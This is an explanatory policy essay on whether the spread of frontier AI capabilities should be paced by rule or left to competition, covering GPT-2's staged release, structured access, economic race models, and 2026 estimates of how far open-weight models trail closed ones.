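# Should the spread of frontier AI capabilities be deliberately paced or left to competition?

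## What does it mean to control the pace and breadth of AI diffusion?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. When training gives a model a new ability, such as finding security holes in software without human help, only the company that built it has access at first. The ability then spreads to selected partners, later to paying customers, and eventually to anyone who can download a comparable model. This spread is capability diffusion. Its pace is how soon each group gets the ability, and its breadth is how many people get it and which functions are switched on for them.

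Diffusion depends on two kinds of decisions, which public debate tends to conflate. Release control is deliberately choosing when a finished model is released, to whom, and with which functions. Development pacing is deliberately limiting how fast companies build more capable models, whether or not they release them. Anthropic used both in late November 2026. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company paused the general release of new advanced models, moved the early training of its next model from November to January, and set a 14-day wait before a newly trained model can be used for research on future ones. Pausing general release does not by itself slow training, and finished models can still be released while a training run is postponed. The 14-day wait slows development by restricting the company's internal use of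 a model, which release rules would not cover.

The word "diffusion" also needs defining. Economists who write about the diffusion of electricity or tractors mean adoption, the share of factories or farms that use them. The US Commerce Department used the word differently in January 2025, when it issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule mainly about exports of advanced chips. (The department announced four months later that it would rescind the rule.) *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) more clearly separates three steps, in which somebody develops a capability, the capability becomes available to various users, and a user does something with it that may cause harm. Diffusion is the second step. Arguments about release are mostly about that step, but adoption matters too, since a capability that nobody uses does neither good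 nor harm.

### Five dates in the life of a capability

It helps to date each stage of a capability's spread. A capability first exists when training produces a model that has it, though outsiders may not hear of it for some time. First outside access comes when someone beyond the company, such as a testing body or a chosen customer, can use the model. General availability begins the day an ordinary customer can sign up. A comparable open-weight model arrives when a developer, quite possibly a different one, publishes weights (the numbers set by training) that anyone can download and run. Adoption happens when people actually use the capability.

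"Comparable" is hard to define. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses the term "adequate substitute" and judges adequacy separately for each capability. A model might replace a withheld one for discovering software vulnerabilities but not for autonomous intrusion. A single withheld model can therefore have several open-weight dates, one for each capability.

Adoption can also lag well behind a model's availability for download. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release from access, which it describes as depending on resourcing, usability and utility. A hospital with no suitable hardware and no staff to run a model gains little from the model's publication. Commey also distinguishes the date weights appear from the date of effective use, and cites Kimi K3, a recent open-weight model that needs a great deal of computing power, as a case where the two dates differ.

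These dates can coincide or fall in a different order. If a developer publishes weights on the first day, first outside access, general availability and the open-weight date are all the same. A rival's open-weight model can also appear before the original developer has opened its own to the public. The diffusion lag is the time from a capability's first appearance to its wide availability from other sources. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls it an adaptation buffer when she considers it as time to prepare.

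Each tool for controlling diffusion acts on some of these dates and leaves the others alone.

| Lever | Date it acts on | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits | First existence | Postpone the capability itself, and with it the later dates |
| Release date | First outside access; general availability | Keeps a finished model inside the company for longer |
| Access list | First outside access | Lets named users in while everyone else waits |
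| Safeguards | General availability, function by function | Put a model on sale with some abilities blocked |
| Price | Adoption | Affects who can afford regular use |
| Publication of weights | Comparable open-weight model | Ends the developer's control for good |
| Chip exports | First existence abroad; adoption abroad | Limit computing power for training rival models and for running models at scale |

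Companies combine these levers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup drawn from the vendors' own pages, describes them as the same underlying model at the same price. Any customer can use Fable. Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic restricts it to organisations that pass a verification programme and enterprise customers who reach it through a security product. Most of the model's capabilities therefore became generally available on 9 November, while the rest remain restricted.

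Developers do not always control how quickly or widely their models are released. In June 2026, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the Trump administration's request. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, relays a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

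No developer has much control over when a capability becomes available in open-weight models. A company can withhold its own weights, but it cannot stop a competitor from publishing something equivalent. This problem was already apparent in the first well-known attempt to use timing as a policy tool.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it on the text of 8 million web pages only to predict the next word, and it could continue a prompt with paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. Because OpenAI worried about fake news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing, it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the first posts say 117 million), and withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code. It knew that some researchers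 could reproduce the work, and hoped only to keep their number small at first and give the field time to talk. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that language researchers reacted largely negatively to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract press attention.

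In May 2019, as MIT Technology Review recounts, OpenAI moved from withholding the model to a "staged release", in which it would publish increasingly large versions up to the full one. That month it published a version with 355 million parameters and gave the larger ones to selected partners in AI and security. It published the version with 774 million, half the full size, in August. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, the date of The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), almost nine months after it announced the model.

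The delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model produced some evidence about its risks. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for genuine *New York Times* articles, though a person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples. By November they had credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

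Preparation went less well. In August OpenAI had written that a detector of machine-written text would probably need to be right at least 99.9% of the time to work. The detector it released with the full model was right about 95% of the time, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. It released the model anyway, arguing partly that publication would help research on detection. OpenAI had listed factors it would weigh in each decision, such as ease of use, demand and the likelihood of replication, but it set no threshold, so it is hard to say what result would have stopped the schedule.

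By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although none had yet published a full-size model, and teams at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had adopted staged releases of their own. Before OpenAI made the full model generally available in November, two master's students at Brown University with no earlier experience in language modelling trained a comparable 1.5-billion-parameter model, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and put the weights online. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that so many people could do the same that the delay protected nobody, and that large models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger models since the summer, and said that it had kept to its plan in order to give the field a complete test case.

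GPT-2's delayed release is weak evidence on whether delay prevents harm. The absence of visible misuse is equally consistent with the schedule having worked and with the model never having been very dangerous. The case does show that a developer can hold a model back for most of a year and learn from doing so, but cannot count on others to wait.

OpenAI also ran the process itself, choosing its own partners and judging its own results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which described the staged release as an attempt to buy time, suggested a neutral "staged release board" to pick the early users. Auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they report something unflattering.

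### From stages to structured access

OpenAI could not reverse any stage of GPT-2's release, because it was giving out the model's weights. It offered its next large language model, GPT-3, through an application programming interface (API, a channel by which one program calls another). Approved users sent text to OpenAI's servers and got text back, while the weights stayed on those servers. Shevlane (2022) built a general theory on this arrangement in *Structured Access*.

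Shevlane observes that a trained model is both information, a file that people can copy and inspect, and a tool that does work. Publishing norms in AI had treated models as information and focused on how much to disclose. But no amount of disclosure permits only good uses, because a model disclosed fully enough to be useful can also be used for harm. For example, Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found replacement code online, which gave them full use of it.

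Under structured access, a developer lets people use an AI model but withholds the information they would need to modify or copy it. This requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, through the design of the model or through procedures such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from getting round those rules by retraining the model or building a copy. With both in place, the developer can monitor how people use the model, block an account, or withdraw a function that turns out to be harmful. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane presents this as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time a technology's effects are clear, it is too late to reverse them.

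Structured access requires somebody to decide who can use a model. Shevlane acknowledges the worry that this concentrates power, but replies that a neutral body or a government could decide instead of the developer. Structured access is also limited because it governs only the model of the developer that adopts it.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, places ways of releasing an AI system on a scale of six levels. At the most closed level, only the developer can use the system, as with DeepMind's Gopher. The next levels are staged release, hosted access through a website or app (ChatGPT), access through an API (GPT-3), downloadable weights (Meta's OPT-175B), and full openness, where the training data and code are also public (the BLOOM language model). More open release lets outsiders audit and study a system more thoroughly and makes power less concentrated, but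 it also weakens control over misuse. Solaiman presents this as a trade-off and does not name a best point on the scale.

Developers can also fail to keep a model at their chosen position on the gradient. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Meta's Llama model leaked a week after researchers could request it, as Bernardi and colleagues note. *Beyond Release* looked at considerations outside the gradient, while more recent work subdivides the gradient's open end. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release for open-weight models but concedes that nobody can contain a model after release. Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders before public release, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with very few restrictions.

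### Two answers to who should set the pace

One reason to base the pace and breadth of AI diffusion on evidence is that some releases are permanent. A developer that delays publishing a model's weights can still publish them later, but it cannot take them back once they are out. Forecasts of what people will do with a new capability are also poor, so it makes sense to release in steps and use what each step reveals to decide the next. Left alone, developers have reason to skip this process, because a company collects the profit from an early release and bears only part of the harm. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) compares this approach to the way society already handles medicines. Laboratories keep inventing compounds, some of them dangerous, but the compounds are tested before they reach pharmacies. On this view, nobody has to stop research, and the public waits some months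 for access in exchange for knowing what it is getting.

One argument for leaving release to competing developers is that if nobody can forecast the uses of a capability, many companies making different bets will learn more about them, and sooner, than a central decision-maker would. Competition also gives more people access to better tools. In November 2026 the three large American laboratories released new flagship models within ten days, and TecAdmin reports that Anthropic cut its price by a fifth while doing so. Restrictions can also block legitimate uses. A filter on virology that hinders a terrorist may also hinder a student or a vaccine researcher. Restrictions may also fail to stop the people they target. Commey argues that withholding a capability delays only those who have no other way to get it, and a foreign intelligence service usually has more ways than a volunteer who maintains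 open-source software. Commey does not conclude that release is better, since it also gives the capability to casual attackers who had no other way to get it. Finally, whoever controls release has a great deal of power and may use it for ends unrelated to safety.

Much of the disagreement depends on how soon a substitute would arrive anyway and whether anyone would use the delay. The answers could differ between capabilities, so a person could consistently want a long delay for help with biological weapons and none for a better coding assistant.

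Few proposals call for only deliberate pacing or only competition. The Observer article wants strict checks before release but no brake on investment or research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs a company that competes hard for customers, wants to slow development itself, which is a different measure from checks before release. *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report in the Times of Israel, describes the industry's plans as depending on cooperation between rivals and, to an extent, on government regulation. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) accepts that somebody should choose the pace but objects to the usual candidates. She would give the decision to a citizens' assembly independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

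## How does competition set the pace when nobody chooses it?

If no citizens' assembly, government or agreement between companies sets the pace, it results from each company deciding whether it would benefit from going faster, given what its rivals are doing. Two forces lead companies to go faster more often than they would collectively prefer.

Suppose three AI companies are each worth $300 billion, and one of them can release its next model a month earlier. Doing so would earn it $5 billion, mostly by taking customers from the other two, but would add one percentage point to the chance of an accident that destroys all three companies. The company's own expected loss is $3 billion, so it goes ahead. The $5 billion is a prize for arriving first, and most of it has only moved from one company to another. The expected loss to all three is $9 billion, and the $6 billion that falls on the other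 two companies is the hazard externality.

Most models of this problem concern development, which determines when a capability first exists. The same forces affect release, because a company usually has to sell an AI model to benefit from developing it.

### An early race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who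 wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous by *ε*. Teams keep cutting precautions until the expected gain and loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or stay at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1.

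With *µ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. Halving the enmity eliminates the risk with two teams and lowers it to 60% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. In the example with two teams and full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67% once both teams know each other's capabilities. The stronger team then knows how many precautions it can take without losing, and takes them in proportion to its lead. If the race is close, it takes very few.

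The teams in this model choose once and then the race ends, so we cannot use the model to estimate how many months competition takes off the schedule.

### Gan's model of a race over time

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models competing laboratories during a "takeoff period", which begins when an AI system can automate machine learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) among serving customers (45% in the baseline), capability research (50%) and safety research (5%). A lab chooses its share for capability research once and keeps it for the whole period. The safety share is fixed, so a larger share for capability research leaves less compute for serving customers.

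The speed of capability progress equals research productivity multiplied by the square root of research compute. Productivity rises tenfold over the period because better models help with research, and each lab's total compute doubles every six months. Progress therefore accelerates so sharply that a lab that takes 18 months to climb the whole capability scale spends about 15 of them on the first half.

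Halving a lab's research share from 50% to 25% delays its arrival by only about four months, from 18 months to 22. Research speed varies with the square root of the share, so the cut slows research at any given moment by 29%. Meanwhile, the lab's compute grows fast enough to double its research capacity every year. The research it has accumulated by month *T* is therefore proportional to 2^(*T*/12) − 1, which is 1.83 at 18 months. At the lower share, that figure must be 1.41 times as large, or 2.59, which takes 22.1 months.

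The danger at each moment follows a second equation:

hazard per month = (*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and *k* is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. *S* is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces both. A year of safety research at the baseline rate adds 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the hazard at every later capability level to 36% of what it would have been. The monthly hazards sum to *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so an *H* of 1.39 corresponds to 75%.

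In this model, delay can raise or lower the total hazard. A slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous level, but it also spends longer there. If nobody learned anything from safety research, slowing down would only add exposure. Gan defines "the value of a month" as the reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay.

The labs also compete for a commercial prize worth half of everything they stand to own at the end. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year by 2.5. Three labs that arrive together each have a one-in-three chance of the prize. If one arrives a year before the other two, its chance rises to 55%. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab owns.

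If one of three racing labs delays for another month, its expected payoff falls by 0.25% because later money is worth less, and by another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize get worse, for a total of 2.75%. Since the other two labs don't wait, total hazard falls by only a third as much as it would if all three did. The lab will therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, all three labs wait together and nobody's odds change, so the labs gain whenever that reduction exceeds 0.25%. The reduction needed to make a racing lab wait is 33 times as large.

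### What the race costs in the model

Gan's results for the baseline are as follows.

| Situation | Compute on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
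| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The gap between 75% and 6% comes from both the contest for the prize and each lab's disregard for part of the hazard it creates, and the contest's share depends on which is removed first. If speed stops affecting the prize, the risk falls to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If labs first count all the hazard they create but still compete for the prize, the risk falls to 33%, and ending the contest closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates acts as though every gain from speed were three times as large, including the gain in its odds of winning. Averaging the two orders, Gan attributes 65% of the gap to the contest. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's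 average share is 44%, and the ignored hazard matters more than the contest.

Restraint by one lab achieves little. If one of the three labs cuts its research share to the 0.06% that the common rule would set, the other two lower theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would achieve.

Requiring more safety research helps more, but racing labs undo some of the benefit. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the labs increase their capability research to 75% and leave none for customers. The risk is then 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if a common rule also limited their speed. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, won't slow the race.

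Complete openness, however, would remove the race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier, and none could win the prize by being faster. Any research a lab added would bring the hazard and the arrival date forward for all of them in the same proportion, so each lab would weigh the two exactly as a common rule does and slow to the pace that rule would set.

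This is a much stronger condition than releasing open weights. A company can publish a model's weights months after training it and keep its research methods secret, which preserves its head start. Gan also leaves out foreign labs, which could read the published findings too. Openness in this model slows development, but it speeds up diffusion, since whatever one lab discovers reaches every other lab at once.

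### How much weight the numbers can bear

The 75% is an input to the model. Gan took it from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The AI Futures Project was "highly uncertain" about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and gave the figure "for the sake of example". The 18 months and the three companies come from the same example. Gan then assumed that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research, and adjusted the effect of a head start until they did. Everything in the table's entry for three racing labs is therefore an assumption, and Gan uses the model to work out what would change if the labs stopped racing.

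There is also some reason to doubt the common rule's answer, a research share of 0.06%, which is close to a complete halt. The share is that low partly because the model leaves out what customers or patients lose by waiting. Gan also assumes that safety research keeps producing knowledge at the same monthly rate while capability barely moves. The AI Futures Project expects extra time to be worth most late in the takeoff, when smarter AI systems can help with safety work. If so, labs would learn less from years spent near the beginning than Gan assumes.

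The model also cannot fit cases where takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, because no value for the effect of a head start leads racing labs to choose a 50% research share. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger into fewer months, so hurrying through it avoids more exposure to that danger. If the effect of a head start is held at its baseline value instead, labs race as fast as they can, with 95% of their compute in research.

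The model also fails to fit if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would then push labs past the assumed 50% share, even without the prize. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, which is below that threshold. The comparison is loose, because those surveys do not cover a takeoff at full speed, which is presumably more dangerous than the average future. But anyone who holds the surveyed view should not rely on Gan's estimate of how much the contest matters.

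I trust the direction of these results more than their size. Competition for a prize makes labs go faster than they would if they set the pace together, and the effect grows as they ignore more of the shared risk.

### Can firms restrain each other without a rule?

Companies lose from a disaster too, so they have their own reasons to be careful. The labs in Gan's model care about survival, but each fixes its research share at the outset and cannot react to the others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which could represent progress in alignment research or in institutions, rises at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

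The outcome depends on the size of that risk. When it is low, both firms race. When it is high, permanent racing is unstable, because a leader does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. In between, either racing or mutual restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In one worked example in this middle range, a leader facing a rival determined to race earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races. A difference of only about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going. The leader would slow down if it expected its rival to do the same after catching up.

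This is a more hopeful result than Gan's, but it requires each firm to see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a firm's rival cannot see a new capability until the firm deploys it. At intermediate levels of risk, a long enough delay between building and deployment makes restraint unsustainable, because a firm can build up a large lead before its rival responds. This is a problem for release control, because a company that holds back a finished model without disclosing what it can do may make its rivals less willing to slow their own development.

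Information about rivals therefore helps here, although it did harm in the 2013 model. Teams in that model move only once, so they can use what they know about a rival only to decide how many precautions to drop. Firms that move repeatedly can use it to reward a rival's restraint.

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and study firms that cannot restart once they stop. In their model, if a firm takes too long to find out that its rival has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Both firms also keep racing if each thinks it likely enough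 that the other will never stop, even though both would prefer to stop.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model an industry whose firms share a fixed pool of resources and divide it between speed and safety. As the industry splits into more firms, more of the pool goes to speed. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Bueno de Mesquita added that this could explain why companies ask for regulation while investing billions in the race, since a common rule would relieve the pressure on all of them.

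They are more optimistic than Gan about one firm acting alone. In their model, a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, the response depends on how large the prize is compared with what the labs own regardless of who wins. At the baseline values, rivals do not respond to a small slowdown and respond only partly to a drastic one. A company would need to know the relative size of the prize to predict whether its restraint would spread, and neither paper measures it.

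The reply that firms lose too is also weaker for ordinary harms than for catastrophes. If criminals use a newly released model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm, while the developer risks some liability and damage to its reputation. Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's model both leave out losses to anyone outside the companies. They therefore estimate how much restraint would suit the industry, and the public might reasonably want more.

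### Do companies behave this way?

If these models are right, we should expect companies to relax their precautions when their rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to do so when it announced a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company tracks and prepares for capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI said that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause had drawn criticism.

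These conditions make the clause much narrower than a promise to match whatever rivals do. But the test of overall risk becomes easier to pass as more dangerous systems become available, because each one adds less to the total than the one before. Each developer could then honestly conclude that its own adjustment made little difference, while together they lowered the standard a long way. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar ratchet, in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others. The clause allows OpenAI to take such a step but is not evidence that it has.

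There is some evidence of haste. The Decoder noted that the framework appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. However, the length of a review is a poor measure of what it would catch. Competitive pressure would explain the shorter reviews, but so might automation, since the framework relies on automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews.

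The timing of product launches is also hard to interpret. The cluster of flagship releases in November 2026 looks like a race, but Anthropic, which released one of them, postponed its next training run later that month.

### Is a short lead worth racing for?

The case for racing assumes that whoever gets ahead will stay ahead long enough to benefit. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes this for countries. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. The belief makes sense only if speed creates a lasting lead, regulation slows innovation substantially, and getting ahead without safeguards makes the country safer. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and an advantage that lasts only months does not justify dismantling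 safeguards.

Abiri also argues that good regulation often helps innovation, but acknowledges that much of the research is about environmental rules. That research applies less easily to AI than the evidence on how quickly rivals catch up does.

Short leads have mixed effects on companies. A company has less reason to hurry if arriving early does less to decide who wins the market. In Gan's model, halving the effect of a head start leads labs to cut their research share from 50% to 8%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. But a company that expects no lead to last may still fear falling behind in the short term, and in the 2013 model, a small gap between competitors left the leading team little room for precautions.

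If progress accelerates, a lead of a few months may be a large lead in capability. In Gan's baseline, the second half of the capability scale takes only the last three months of the takeoff period, so a rival three months behind would be just halfway up the scale when the leader reached the top. Someone who expects this kind of acceleration can accept Abiri's figures and still think the race is worth winning. But in Gan's calibration, those three months also account for three quarters of the total hazard, so racing is most dangerous then.

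## How long can a capability be held back before others have it?

A company's lead over its rivals also limits how long it can keep a capability from the public, since any rival may release a substitute. Groups that measured the lag in 2026 estimated that open-weight models trail comparable closed models (whose weights the developer keeps private) by two to seven months, usually counting from the closed model's release.

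### Why the frontier gets dearer while a fixed capability gets cheaper

Over longer periods, capabilities spread because they become cheaper to reproduce. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. An investment of *i* dollars buys a number of computing operations *b*, and an algorithm turns those operations into performance *p*:

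*b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) and *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Hardware and algorithms both improve with time. Between 2006 and 2021, the number of operations a dollar of AI hardware could perform doubled about every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the operations needed for a given accuracy every nine months, a factor of 2.5 a year. Together, these gains make a given level of performance about 3.6 times cheaper each year. Actual training costs have fallen at similar rates. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which is a fall by a factor of 3.8 a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall by a factor of 3.2 a year.

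Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less and more developers can reach it, from a performance effect, in which a given budget buys a better model. Because of the performance effect, the biggest spenders move on to new capabilities while smaller developers are reaching the old ones. The biggest spenders have also raised their budgets. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, more than 20 times as much as GPT-3. The newest capability therefore costs more every year, even though the cost of any particular capability falls. Leaders lose their advantage only where performance can barely improve further, as with recognizing handwritten digits, which classifiers have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s.

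Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a government can track how close anyone is to human-level AI, a frontier target, by watching the few companies with the largest computing clusters. But stopping novices from getting help with an attack on the power grid is a fixed-capability target, which requires watching a growing number of people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but would eventually have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

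How fast the number grows depends on how fast costs fall. Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train when it first appears.

| Yearly fall in cost | Time until it costs $1 million | Cost after four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | $69 million |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | $55 million |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | $26 million |

The lowest rate is slightly below what Pilz and colleagues' examples imply, and those examples are an image classifier and a single language model whose price rests on a company's claim. The two higher rates are assumptions, but they are hard to rule out given data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored higher than the original GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, with about a sixth of the training compute.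 At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of a little under three each year. DeepSeek's R1 model of May 2025 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet after three months with an eighth of the compute, which would be a fall of several thousand times if it continued for a year. That pair doesn't establish a trend, since the two companies may simply have differed in efficiency and the compute figures are estimates, but it does show that the estimated rate depends heavily on which models one compares.

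At all three rates, the capability still costs tens of millions of dollars after four months. Falling costs alone therefore cannot explain a lag of a few months. Lags that short depend on well-funded developers who are close behind the leaders and willing to give their models away.

### How long the lag is now

Epoch AI's main estimate is that open-weight models were an average of four months behind the leading model between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It had put the average at three months in October 2025, so the lag may have grown slightly. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. Because index scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples.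 This test is rather lenient. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag was six months.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' cyber skills directly for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a cipher. It also ran them on simulated corporate networks, including one where a 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

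On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. In the simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier when it was released. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it found in internal tests through most of 2025. It trusts the simulated attacks less because it has fewer of them and the networks had no active defenders.

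AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. It also does not claim to know whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps in cyber ability seen in April 2026 in two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For AI in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* earlier gave a range of four to eight months, using other organisations' data.

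Several newer estimates use different measures. Mozilla used the length of task that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cyber version of Epoch's index. The most recent estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses a general index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

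| Estimate | Date (2026) | What it compares | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General benchmark index | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI | July | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, via Tom's Hardware | September | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
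| Barry | October | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General benchmark index | 93 days |

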